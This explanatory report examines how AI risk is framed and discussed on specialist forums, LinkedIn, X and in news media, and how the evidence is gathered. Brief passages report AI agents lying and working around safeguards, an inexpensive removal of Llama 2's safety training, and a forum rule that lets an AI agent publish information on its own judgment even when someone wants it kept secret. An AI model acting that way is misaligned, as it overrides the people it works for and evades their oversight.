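# How AI risk is discussed on forums, social networks and in the news, and how messages pass between them

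## What counts as AI risk, and where is it discussed?

AI risk is possible harm from artificial intelligence. The term covers harm that already happens, such as hiring software that marks down women, and harm that may never happen, such as human extinction. People who study the subject closely argue about it on specialist websites. They and a much larger public also argue about it on LinkedIn, X and in the press, often using the same words to mean different things.

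### What people mean by it

Some people who talk about AI risk mean present harms, such as biased decisions about jobs or welfare, lost privacy and lost work. Others mean misuse, where someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance by running scams, breaking into computers or seeking help with a biological weapon. A third meaning is loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, describes it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Extinction is the worst outcome that people associate with loss of control, though a misused pathogen could in principle cause it too. Specialists class extinction as an existential risk, a term that also covers a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

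The meanings overlap. For example, a fake sexual image of a real person is both a present harm and a case of misuse. Loss of control can also happen slowly, as people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens.

Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for the sudden version. A system must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to use that capability, and people must deploy it where it has the chance to do so. Alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers and users intend, concerns the second condition. In one experiment, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This did no harm, but the agent had learned a goal the researchers didn't intend.

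Experts disagree on whether such failures could grow into a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues report that some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *AI going rogue?* (2026), from the Swiss research institute Human-IST, reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers and finds many bold claims about existential risk with little to back them. This finding concerns the quality of the published arguments and does not establish how large the risk is.

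Two people can accept the sentence "AI safety matters" and still agree on very little. A lawyer who handles discrimination cases may take it as a call to audit the software that screens job applicants, while a regular on a specialist forum may take it as a call to keep future systems under human control.

Lawmakers also disagree about what AI safety means. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents that both promise safe AI. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats safety as a matter of audits, limits on data use and protection from discrimination. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a system could satisfy either document and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", meaning an idea loose enough for groups to work together on without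 settling what it is. The disagreement still surfaced at the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, where Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

Researchers are no more consistent. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that many people in the field would accept a broad definition that includes any work to reduce harm from AI, but often speak and act as if only work on catastrophes from future systems counted. Yet few published papers are about catastrophes. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers and classed only 28 of them, or 1.3%, as work on catastrophic risk. Most abstracts named something a model does, such as producing a bad output or giving way to an attack, and 37% mentioned no harm. Both can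 be true, because a researcher who is worried about future catastrophes may write a paper on resisting attacks without mentioning that worry.

A second research community, usually called AI ethics, concentrates on bias, fairness, labour conditions and the environment. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and found that 83.1% of co-author links stayed within one camp, but 51% of authors with at least two papers had matched keywords from both the safety and ethics lists. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI harms today, while safety researchers say that a demand for "justice" gives engineers too little to build.

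### Where the arguments take place

Specialist forums are discussion sites for people who study or follow AI risk closely. The best known is LessWrong, which the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 as a place to practise better reasoning. According to *Welcome to LessWrong!*, the team that runs the site is motivated mainly by wanting powerful AI to turn out well. Its sister site, the Alignment Forum, carries more technical research. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time and counts AI among its main causes.

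LinkedIn is a professional network with over a billion users, where colleagues, clients and possible employers can see what people write. On X, formerly Twitter, anyone can read a post by default, and users choose whom to follow. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) describes X as the place where people who make AI news debate it before the rest of the media catch up. Those people are a tiny part of X's audience, and X is no longer the largest network of its type. In January 2026, Threads had 141.5 million daily mobile users and X had 125 million. People also argue about AI on Reddit, TikTok and Bluesky.

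General media are the newspapers, broadcasters, news sites and popular podcasts made for people with no special knowledge. Unlike the other venues, they have editors who decide what gets published.

| Venue | Who may post | Real names? | Who or what decides visibility | Usual length | What success earns the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist forums | Anyone with an account, though moderators screen newcomers; the Alignment Forum restricts posting to approved members | Optional; pseudonyms are common | Members' votes (karma), a post's age, moderators | Often thousands of words | Karma, detailed replies, a name among researchers |
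| LinkedIn | Anyone with a profile | Yes, under the site's rules | The company's ranking software, helped by contacts' reactions | A few short paragraphs | Professional standing, contacts, work |
| X and similar open networks | Anyone with an account | Optional; pseudonyms are common | Ranking software, reposts, follower numbers | A few sentences, or a chain of short posts | Reach, followers, sometimes a journalist's call |
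| General media | Journalists, and outsiders whom editors invite | Usually, for writers and sources alike | Editors first, then search engines and sharing | Several hundred words and up; podcasts can run for hours | Public and political attention |

The table gives the usual case. Paying subscribers can publish whole essays on X, and some forum posts are two lines long.

### Norms, status signals, frames and context collapse

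A norm is a shared expectation about how to speak, which people maintain through approval and disapproval. One norm on LessWrong is to express uncertainty in numbers. The *New User's Guide to LessWrong* suggests giving a probability of 1% or lower where most people would say "extremely unlikely". This habit produced the term "p(doom)", a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. LinkedIn has different norms, and a sales manager would break one by posting a p(doom) for her employer's product there.

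Status signals show an audience that a speaker deserves attention. Examples include a job title at a leading AI company, a Nobel Prize, and a resignation that costs the speaker money. Some signals are numbers that a site displays beside a user's name. Marwick and boyd (2010), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, observed that Twitter gave its users a measure of social rank by displaying their follower counts. Such numbers are much less effective outside the site that displays them. For example, a high karma score on LessWrong will mean nothing to most newspaper editors.

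Framing an issue means choosing which side of it to stress, which suggests what the problem is and who should fix it. If a chatbot refuses to write a joke about a politician, one report may present the refusal as a sensible safeguard and another as censorship by a technology company. *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) studied the second kind of framing on Fox News. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals. It found competing frames about how developers make AI, whether AI is a tool or something closer to a mind, and whether to slow its development or speed it up. People who see AI as a tool will tend to blame a careless user or maker, while those who see it as a mind may blame the system itself.

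Context collapse occurs when several audiences with different expectations read words meant for one of them. In person, people talk one way in a job interview and another way in a bar. Marwick and boyd asked Twitter users whom they pictured when they wrote, and received 226 replies from 181 people. Many pictured friends, or an ideal reader much like themselves. Others pictured what the researchers call the "nightmare reader", a parent, partner or boss, and avoided subjects that might upset that person. The sample was not representative and the site has changed a lot since, but talk about AI shows the same difficulty. In September 2026 an employee of the AI company Anthropic wrote on X that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Colleagues who trade such estimates would read this as one more rough guess, but someone who met it in a news story could take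 it for a research finding or a confession.

### From forum posts to the front page

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. An online community formed around the idea in the 2000s. Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on how to reason, and LessWrong grew out of their readership. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wider educated public, and two years later a group of machine-learning researchers turned parts of it into engineering problems in the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Most people had still not heard of the argument when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

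Two open letters followed in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Even so, the idea stayed largely out of the US Senate until 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). In July that year, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. By mid-September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, extinction was front-page news and senators on the left and right were discussing it.

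### Why the evidence is uneven

Data for comparing these venues is hard to get. Researchers used to collect Twitter posts through an API, a channel that lets outside programs request data from a site. *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy* (Stanusch and Rogers, 2026) reports that X closed its research API in 2023 and that LinkedIn's is practically unusable for independent work. Researchers are left with scraping, in which software copies posts as they appear on screen, and this breaches both companies' terms.

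The study by Stanusch and Rogers shows how this affects the results. It examined how people on LinkedIn and X discussed AI in the weeks after OpenAI dismissed and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Stanusch and Rogers used newly made accounts to gather about 1,900 posts from LinkedIn. X limited how many posts an account could view in a day, so for X they listed organisations found through Google searches, looked for three staff accounts at each, and scraped those. This method favoured chief executives and managers, and English speakers in rich countries. Of some 1,700 posts from X, about 280 mentioned Altman or OpenAI. Stanusch and Rogers say that other starting points could have produced a different set of posts, since outsiders do not understand how either site ranks what it shows. Their work is good evidence that certain views were present on each network, but only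 weak evidence of how common those views were.

Other researchers have faced different limits. *Cross-Platform Framing of AI Ethics* (2025) uses 300 posts from Twitter and 300 from Reddit. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), which compares how several channels present AI in health, has TikTok posts only up to August 2024 because of an unresolved error in TikTok's API. Pangram Labs, a company that detects AI-written text, works around the platforms with a browser extension that scans whatever its users scroll past, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* (2026). The extension captures real feeds, but only those of people who chose to install an AI detector.

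Anyone can read LessWrong's archive, but academics have paid the forum little attention, according to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how its members' talk about risk has changed. Newspapers are the easiest to study, because searchable archives go back decades and a researcher can count every article that mentions a given word.

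## What do specialist forums reward?

Specialist forums reward people who argue at length, admit doubt and know what other members have already written. On LessWrong, moderators and voters enforce these preferences at several points before a post reaches the front page.

### How LessWrong filters and ranks writing

LessWrong moderators read every newcomer's first post or comment before it goes live. According to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, they look for a clear introduction and some awareness of earlier arguments on the subject. They hold newcomers who write about AI to a higher standard, because so many people now arrive to discuss it. Rejected submissions go on a separate page without the writer's name, so that readers can check the moderators' judgement. Moderators also watch the next few submissions from anyone they accept, and they can limit how often a member posts.

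Moderators then decide whether a post gets "Frontpage" status. LessWrong reserves this for posts that bear on the community's main interests, don't depend on recent events, and try to explain rather than persuade. Other posts are "personal blogposts". Readers see these in the homepage's list of latest posts only if they tick a box, but the posts still appear in its feed of recent discussion when someone comments on them. A post urging readers to support a bill in Congress this week would probably not get Frontpage status, however good its arguments.

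New posts start near the top of the list of recent posts and sink as they get older, but those with high karma sink more slowly. Moderators also feature about three posts a week and email them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

Some members' votes count for more than others'. Anyone can cast a strong vote by holding the button down, and its weight depends on the voter's own karma. These are some of the weights in LessWrong's *Vote Strength*:

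| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | 1 point |
| 100 | 1 point | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 2 points | 6 points |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 9 points |
| 25,000 | 2 points | 10 points |
| 100,000 | 2 points | 13 points |
| 500,000 | 2 points | 16 points |

Suppose 20 new members, each with fewer than ten karma, upvote a post. Each of their votes adds one point, even a strong one, so the post has 20 points. Two members with 25,000 karma then cast strong downvotes worth ten points each, which brings the score to zero. A member with 1,000 karma casts an ordinary downvote, and the score falls to −2, although 20 of the 23 voters upvoted the post. (This leaves out the author's own vote, which the site adds automatically.) A reader who hovers over the score can see how many people voted, but anyone scrolling past sees only the negative score, which makes the forum seem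 to dislike the post.

In the discussion under LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, one member recalls that the developers partly wanted to stop a rush of new users from overwhelming the site's culture. The EA Forum uses the same weights (*Vote strength*), and some of its members object to them. *Revisiting the karma system* argues that the most active members are probably also the most committed to the group's beliefs, so giving them heavier votes amplifies any groupthink. Defenders answer that equal votes would give control to whoever turned up when a post became popular. Both sides have a point, since the weights reduce the influence of all newcomers, whether they are careless or right.

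Comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum have a second vote for agreement, so a reader can upvote a comment because the argument is interesting and also mark that they think it's wrong. On the EA Forum, which copied the idea from LessWrong, only the regular vote changes the author's karma, so a dissenter can build a good reputation even if most readers disagree with them. LessWrong's posts have no separate agreement vote, although the guide asks members to apply the same distinction when voting on them.

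### Rules on AI-written text

A long, orderly post used to be decent evidence that someone had thought about a problem, but chatbots have weakened that evidence. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader reports seeing 15 to 20 posts a day, mostly by brand-new users, and says the long, complicated ones with no upvotes were usually AI-generated.

In 2025, LessWrong asked members to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text and to vouch for all of it. The moderators later admitted they had enforced the policy inconsistently, and LessWrong replaced it in March 2026. Writers must now put AI-written text in a labelled block that names the model. This includes text that a person wrote and an AI heavily revised, or the reverse. Light AI editing, code and help with research need no label. Software rejects posts that appear to contain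 too much AI text outside the blocks, and moderators are unlikely to approve a newcomer's post that consists mostly of these blocks.

The moderators want a post to be testimony, meaning that it tells readers what its author believes. An author should be able to explain why she is so confident about a claim, but she may not be able to if a chatbot made the claim stronger while tidying her prose.

Neel Nanda, who researches how AI models work internally, objected in the comments on LessWrong. He often dictates a draft, has an AI model turn it into prose in his own style, and edits the result. He feared he would have to label several of his most widely read posts as machine-written. Moderators replied that his posts were fine and none of them would have set off the detector. Another member defended the same method, but later reported that the cleaned-up transcripts were "basically useless" and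 that he was rewriting everything by hand.

The EA Forum (2026) is more permissive. It first asked writers to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed trivial help while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. Since July 2026 the site has run each post through Pangram's detector and labelled those that score high enough, from "Partly AI-written" to "~Entirely AI Written". Readers then decide whether to keep reading.

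LessWrong also normally requires AI agents to have a human collaborator who vouches for the text. The moderators let an agent post alone if it has little-known information and believes, after careful consideration, that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. This exception applies even if someone wants the information kept secret.

### The style that earns karma

Conceding an argument in public can be a status signal on LessWrong, though in many other places a speaker loses some standing by doing it. According to LessWrong's guide for newcomers, members applaud people for saying "oops". The guide quotes an old chat message from someone astonished to have watched two members argue about economics for about six rounds until one announced that he had changed his mind.

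The guide also encourages stating probabilities, which serves a similar purpose because a number makes it easier to see later that someone was wrong. Many authors also open with an "epistemic status", a short note on how far to trust what follows. An author might write that she is fairly sure of her main argument but has read only two of the papers it relies on.

Under the commenting guidelines, members should try to work out what an opponent is thinking before assuming they are stupid or evil. The guidelines also discourage appeals to authority, so credentials carry less weight than they do almost everywhere else. A Nobel laureate who joined would start with no karma and a one-point vote, though many members would recognise the name.

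Newcomers may find the vocabulary the hardest part. Yudkowsky's original series ran to about 700 posts, and the guide compares knowing its main concepts to knowing calculus at a mathematics conference. "Making beliefs pay rent", for example, means that a belief should lead you to expect some observations and not others. Such phrases save time among people who know them, but they also show who has done the reading. A journalist or civil servant who finds the page through a search engine usually hasn't done it.

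These are mostly the forum's own descriptions of itself, and its guide concedes that members don't always live up to them.

### The Alignment Forum and the EA Forum

The Alignment Forum is narrower and harder to join. The same team runs it, and everything posted there also appears on LessWrong, with a separate karma score from the Alignment Forum's members. To join, a researcher must gain "significant trust" from those members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that, according to the moderators, working on alignment professionally isn't enough, so even a widely published professor may have to prove herself again in blog posts.

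The EA Forum is easier to enter. A moderator checks each newcomer's first post there too, but the forum describes this as a measure against spam and tells people they don't need permission to post. The site also covers global health and animal welfare, so someone writing about AI can't assume that readers follow alignment research. Some members have complained that posts about the effective altruism community itself tend to get more karma than technical ones, because everyone has an opinion on the community and few people can judge a technical argument.

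### How members write about AI risk

*From Paperclips to Bombs* tests some of this against members' posts. The researchers collected posts tagged "ai-risk" and "alignment" from 30 November 2021 to 30 November 2023, a year on either side of ChatGPT's release. Cleaning the data left 884 posts.

The researchers began by closely reading a small sample of the most upvoted posts and comments on two topics, and found a different framing in each. In the abstract framing, the danger comes from the AI itself. A future system pursues some goal and destroys humanity along the way, as in the thought experiment about a machine that turns the world into paperclips. In the tangible framing, people misuse existing systems, for instance to write malware or build bombs. Since the sample was chosen by upvotes, members evidently reward both framings.

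Abstract and tangible posts also differ in style. One abstract post argues that if you picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Its author imagines the plans "weighted by length, in any extant formal language" and doesn't explain what that means. A tangible post reports an experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model anyone could download.

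To measure the balance across all 884 posts, the researchers wrote 32 typical sentences for each framing. A small language model scored how closely each post resembled the two sets, and a program assigned the post to the closer one. To check the program, three people classified 40 posts separately and then resolved their disagreements. The program matched their final classifications on 85% of the posts. Before resolving disagreements, any two of the people had agreed about 80% of the time, so the distinction is blurry even for careful readers. Because the sample was small, the program's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%.

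After ChatGPT's release, the share of posts with the tangible framing rose from 28.5% to 39.5%, though most posts were still abstract. In a stricter analysis, the researchers dropped the 45% of posts that the program classified least confidently and calculated an effect size, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. It was 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.29 for GPT-4, the more powerful model that followed in March 2023. The researchers call the ChatGPT effect medium to large, but by the usual convention it is between small (0.2) and medium (0.5). The GPT-4 effect was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the posts that the program classified most confidently. The releases were less than four months apart, and the study can't cleanly separate their effects from each other or from the arrival of new members.

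The researchers also checked whether the two framings came from rival camps. When they included posts that the program found hard to classify, 94% of authors had used both framings. When they counted only the clearest posts, the figure was 2.3%. They concluded that most members take part in one shared discussion.

The 94% figure is hard to take at face value. The original collection held 901 posts by 454 authors, an average of just under two each. For 94% of authors to have written at least one post of each kind, almost all of them would have had to write two or three posts, and forum posts are rarely spread so evenly. The measure may be counting individual posts that mix both framings, which the human readers had struggled to classify. Mixed posts would still be evidence against two hostile camps, but weaker evidence than the 94% suggests.

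### Who the members are

The same researchers report that the median age of respondents to LessWrong's 2023 community survey was 29. About 89% reported being assigned male at birth, 79% were white and half lived in the United States. Two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, and 57% worked in computing. Two-thirds were atheists, and 64% favoured consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its results.

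Only 558 people answered the survey, on a site with close to 1.7 million visits a month. That figure counts visits rather than people, and most visitors never post, but the respondents chose to take part and were probably keener than average. The average reported IQ of 134 is even less reliable, because only a quarter of respondents gave a figure. The survey is enough to show that young men who work with computers are heavily over-represented, but not by exactly how much.

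### The "epistemic community"

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors studied the AI safety field as outsiders. They call it an epistemic community, a group with shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge. They examined web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that these reinforce one another.

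The paper opens with an imagined student who worries about the ethics of computing. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. She takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading the forums' papers on making these models safer. At each step she meets people who hold much the same view of what matters. Money helped the community grow, notably in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded many of its projects before his exchange went bankrupt. Members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so ideas that begin on a forum can reach a government without passing through an academic journal.

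*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns, based on the study, that the community may become a monoculture and that it relies heavily on trust and reputation. The paper proposes formal rules as a remedy, such as requiring researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can check and challenge their claims.

Ahmed goes further in a later podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, where she describes a field that keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American fear of China. Her paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose editors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, believe that a few wealthy industrialists constrain what computer scientists can publish. Forum members could fairly answer that these critics are also a community with shared values.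 The study explains how beliefs spread and gain influence, but beliefs that spread through friends and grants can still be true.

When someone shared the paper's abstract on LessWrong, a reader complained that it was hard to read and never gave the main point. The complaint almost exactly matches the guide's advice to newcomers. The person who shared the abstract replied that they hadn't written it, and the discussion ended after three comments.

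### Insularity and speed

Celia Ford makes a similar criticism in Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Ford reports that researchers, funders and company staff often live, work and date within the same small circles in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. People there can mistake groupthink for truth, and a few ideas can set the priorities of a whole field. Language researchers have complained, for example, that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. The split between AI safety and AI ethics researchers has some of the same causes.

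The field also loses respect because it is insular. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Ford that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". He has written on LessWrong that some of the forum's unsupported claims lead established researchers to see its members as overconfident beginners. When he asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

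A reader of Transformer adds that people who write mainly for one another never learn to write for anyone else, so their public appeals rely on calculations about billions of future lives and include few human stories. A separate dispute is whether specialists should change their language for outsiders or speak just as bluntly to everyone.

Defenders reply that outside review is slow and often poor. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Reviewers work unpaid, and enough of them now use ChatGPT to write their reviews that a leading conference has condemned the practice. Machine-learning researchers across the field already post papers online before review, and a forum post can attract detailed criticism quickly. These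 are good reasons not to wait for journals, but weaker reasons to rely on forum comments, because commenters tend to share the author's assumptions and the votes of the most established members count most.

In a 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, compares science to a court to explain why it moves slowly. A judge throws out rumours about a defendant, even when they are real evidence, because a system that admitted them would make more mistakes. Scientists are similarly strict about speculation, which delays their conclusions. The chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and Cotra reckons it took about another 80 years for scientists to reach a consensus.

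Cotra thinks AI may leave too little time for these cautious norms, and that they "have a serious chance of getting us killed". METR, where she works, has had this difficulty in its own research. In a randomised trial, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down slightly. When METR tried to test tools from late 2025, the experiment failed because some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid the risk of having to do their normal tasks without AI.

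She still doesn't want governments to act on speculation alone. She argues that loosening the link between science and policy would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than sensible AI laws. She has some sympathy for critics who consider estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to guide policy, though she strongly disagrees with them about the risk itself. She hopes researchers can reach agreement much faster than they did on climate change, because they can now study thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards instead of arguing about imaginary systems.

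Arrhenius is a convenient example because he turned out to be right about warming. Plenty of speculative warnings came to nothing, and people rarely cite them. A careful reader in 1896 would have had trouble telling whether he was right, as readers of a forum post about AI do today.

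## How do LinkedIn, X and other social networks differ?

On specialist forums, people can write under a pseudonym and earn a reputation from karma alone. LinkedIn shows the author's real name and job beside every post, so a post about AI can win or lose the author a client. Posts on X, Bluesky, Reddit, YouTube and TikTok are less closely tied to people's careers. Researchers have found differences in how people talk about AI on these sites, but some come from how the researchers chose which posts to study.

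### What LinkedIn rewards

People are careful about how they appear and what opinions they share on LinkedIn. *Wearing Many (Social) Hats* (2017) compared profile pictures on several networks and found that 90% of those on LinkedIn were portraits of one person, compared with fewer than 60% on Facebook and Instagram. In the interviews for *Silence and Noise* (2026), a study of self-censorship on social media, participants said that expressing personal beliefs on LinkedIn could have professional consequences.

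The same person may be less careful on X than on LinkedIn. *VIKI* (2025) matched software developers' accounts on different sites. One developer wrote well-structured LinkedIn posts about a chatbot they had built, but replied to people on X with insults. One case is weak evidence, but the study also found no significant difference between the two sites in the broad professional interests that popular developers showed. A difference in tone between LinkedIn and X therefore needn't mean that the sites attract people in different lines of work.

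A consultant who trains companies to use AI, for example, can advertise her services on LinkedIn by posting about how a client saved time, and can show that she manages people well by posting about leading a nervous team through the change. She can also safely write about "responsible AI", the usual corporate term for work on fairness, privacy and oversight, because it makes her look prudent. If she writes that AI may kill everyone, her clients may wonder why she helps companies use it. The incentives are different for someone who warns about AI for a living, such as a safety researcher looking for a job at a non-profit, but few LinkedIn users are in that position.

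LinkedIn's readers also seem to prefer good news. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 995,629 public LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words from June 2025 to February 2026. It compared each post with others by the same person, because some people are more popular than others. Software scored each post's tone from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). A rise of one point, for example from neutral to wholly positive, went with about 35% more reactions and comments. Posts with a link got 17% less engagement, while posts that asked readers to comment got about 60% more comments.

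If these patterns hold at the extremes, a safety researcher's grim summary of a new paper, with a link to it, will get less than half as much engagement as their cheerful post of the same length about a conference, with no link. Wu and colleagues didn't examine posts about AI risk separately, and they can't show that tone caused the difference. Their sample also leans towards popular posts, since part of it consists of posts that other users had commented on or reacted to.

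LinkedIn's stated priorities are consistent with this. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, a LinkedIn spokesperson describes the company's focus as "surfacing professional conversations that help people advance their careers". Warnings that AI could end many careers don't obviously fit that focus.

### Posts that AI wrote

Many LinkedIn users let AI write for them, which makes it harder to know what they think about AI. The AI-detection company Pangram used its browser extension to scan 1,002,627 posts on five sites, and published the results in July 2026. According to PPC Land, LinkedIn supplied about a third of these posts but 62% of those that Pangram classified as AI-generated. 404 Media reports that among posts of more than 250 words, 41% were AI-generated on LinkedIn, about a third on X, and about a tenth on Reddit and Substack.

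Pangram concludes that people are more willing to let AI write for them where they use their real names. They have more to gain from a polished post when an employer may read it. For years, LinkedIn also made this easy with an AI writing button in the box where users compose posts.

Pangram has a commercial interest in these figures. It sells detection software, with individual plans at $12.50 a month according to Pangram's *AI Detector*, and Substack announced a partnership with it in the same month as the report. Pangram puts its false alarm rate at about one in 10,000. Its chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media, where Pangram used to advertise, that the true share of AI text is probably higher than the data shows, because people who install a detector tend to avoid AI writing. The data could also overstate the share, since these people may work in technology or marketing, where feeds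 could contain more AI text than usual.

Wu and colleagues tested a related detector, EditLens, an openly available model that Pangram helped to develop. It falsely classified 6.6% of LinkedIn posts from 2012 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed, as AI-generated. It flagged 23.2% of the recent posts, so AI writing has clearly increased, but the estimated share depends heavily on the detector. EditLens isn't the model behind Pangram's July figures, and Wu and colleagues cite independent tests in which Pangram's own detector raised few false alarms.

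Wu and colleagues followed LinkedIn users over time and found that those who came to rely more on AI got 5.6% more engagement per post and posted 10.7% more often, which gives users a reason to keep using it. Most of AI's advantage seems to come from ordinary features of the posts, mainly that they are longer and have fewer links. The heaviest AI users wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the lightest users, and wrote more about jobs and technology. The study doesn't show whether using AI leads people to write less about politics or whether people who avoid politics are more inclined to use AI.

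Readers can't easily tell AI-rewritten LinkedIn posts from the human-written originals. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two AI models rewrite each of six real posts from before 2020 in four ways. They then showed 214 people an unlabelled mix of originals and rewrites. Participants correctly identified which were which 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, and on average they trusted the rewrites as much as the originals. The instruction that raised trust most also told the AI to add an idea that the post's author had never mentioned.

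As the previous section explained, LessWrong's moderators want a post to state what its author believes. It is riskier to assume that a LinkedIn post does so. If 50 managers post that AI needs "guardrails, not fear", they may all have reached the same conclusion, or they may all have asked a chatbot to improve a rough draft.

In July 2026 LinkedIn added a button marked "seems like AI slop", which users clicked more than a million times in two weeks (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). The company reported that posts it classified as slop were getting 40% fewer views than a few weeks earlier, and said it would replace its AI rewriting tool with a proofreader. Wu's data ends before these changes, so AI-written posts may no longer do as well as they did.

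### Sam Altman's dismissal on LinkedIn and X

The most direct comparison of LinkedIn and X is Stanusch and Rogers's study of reactions to OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, whom it rehired within five days. The argument soon widened from Altman to AI in general.

The researchers closely read only a small part of the roughly 3,600 posts they gathered. On LinkedIn, they mapped which hashtags people used together and read ten posts from each main cluster. They also read the 50 posts tagging Altman's account that had the most engagement. On X, they mapped who had reposted whom among posts that mentioned Altman or OpenAI. They then read the four most-liked posts by the two most prominent accounts in each cluster. Finally, they grouped the posts into what they call "imaginaries", meaning shared pictures of what a technology is and where it is going.

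Three of these pictures stood out on LinkedIn. The first showed Altman as a hero and lone visionary. One post compared him to Hercules, and others held him up as a model for bold leaders. The second concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Users speculated that a rumoured OpenAI algorithm called Q was a step towards AGI, and some wrote that humanity must either align such a system with human values or prepare for extinction. In the third, users doubted that governments understood AI well enough to regulate it, and some thought the industry should govern itself better instead. Many people also used the news to advertise a course, a company or their own skills.

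Stanusch and Rogers found talk of superintelligence on X as well, along with much more open criticism. Some users didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves, so they demanded that governments do it. Others complained that white men ran the industry, or accused OpenAI of ignoring racism after its head of research posted calls for the annihilation of Palestinians. Users also complained about copyright and about systems that even their makers couldn't explain.

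LinkedIn users discussed extinction despite the site's professional norms. In these posts, they presented it as part of a story about how powerful AI would become, and it is easier to tell that story in front of an employer than to accuse a named company of racism.

Stanusch and Rogers use two terms for how this kind of talk can protect the industry. "Premediation" means treating an imagined future as though it had already arrived, so that complaints about the present seem minor. "Preclusion" means admitting that a problem exists but presenting the industry as best able to solve it. If a journalist asks a company why its hiring software rejects so many women, an executive who replies that the real issue is the superintelligence coming in five years is using premediation. He is using preclusion if he replies that bias is a serious problem, that his engineers are working on it and that politicians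 would only get in their way.

The terms describe the effect a statement may have, whatever the speaker intends. Someone who sincerely fears extinction could write the same post as someone who wants to change the subject. Stanusch and Rogers didn't measure whether talk of the future displaced complaints about the present. They found no significant discussion of AI's effects on the climate or labour, which fits their argument, but people reacting to a boardroom dispute had little reason to mention data centres' electricity use.

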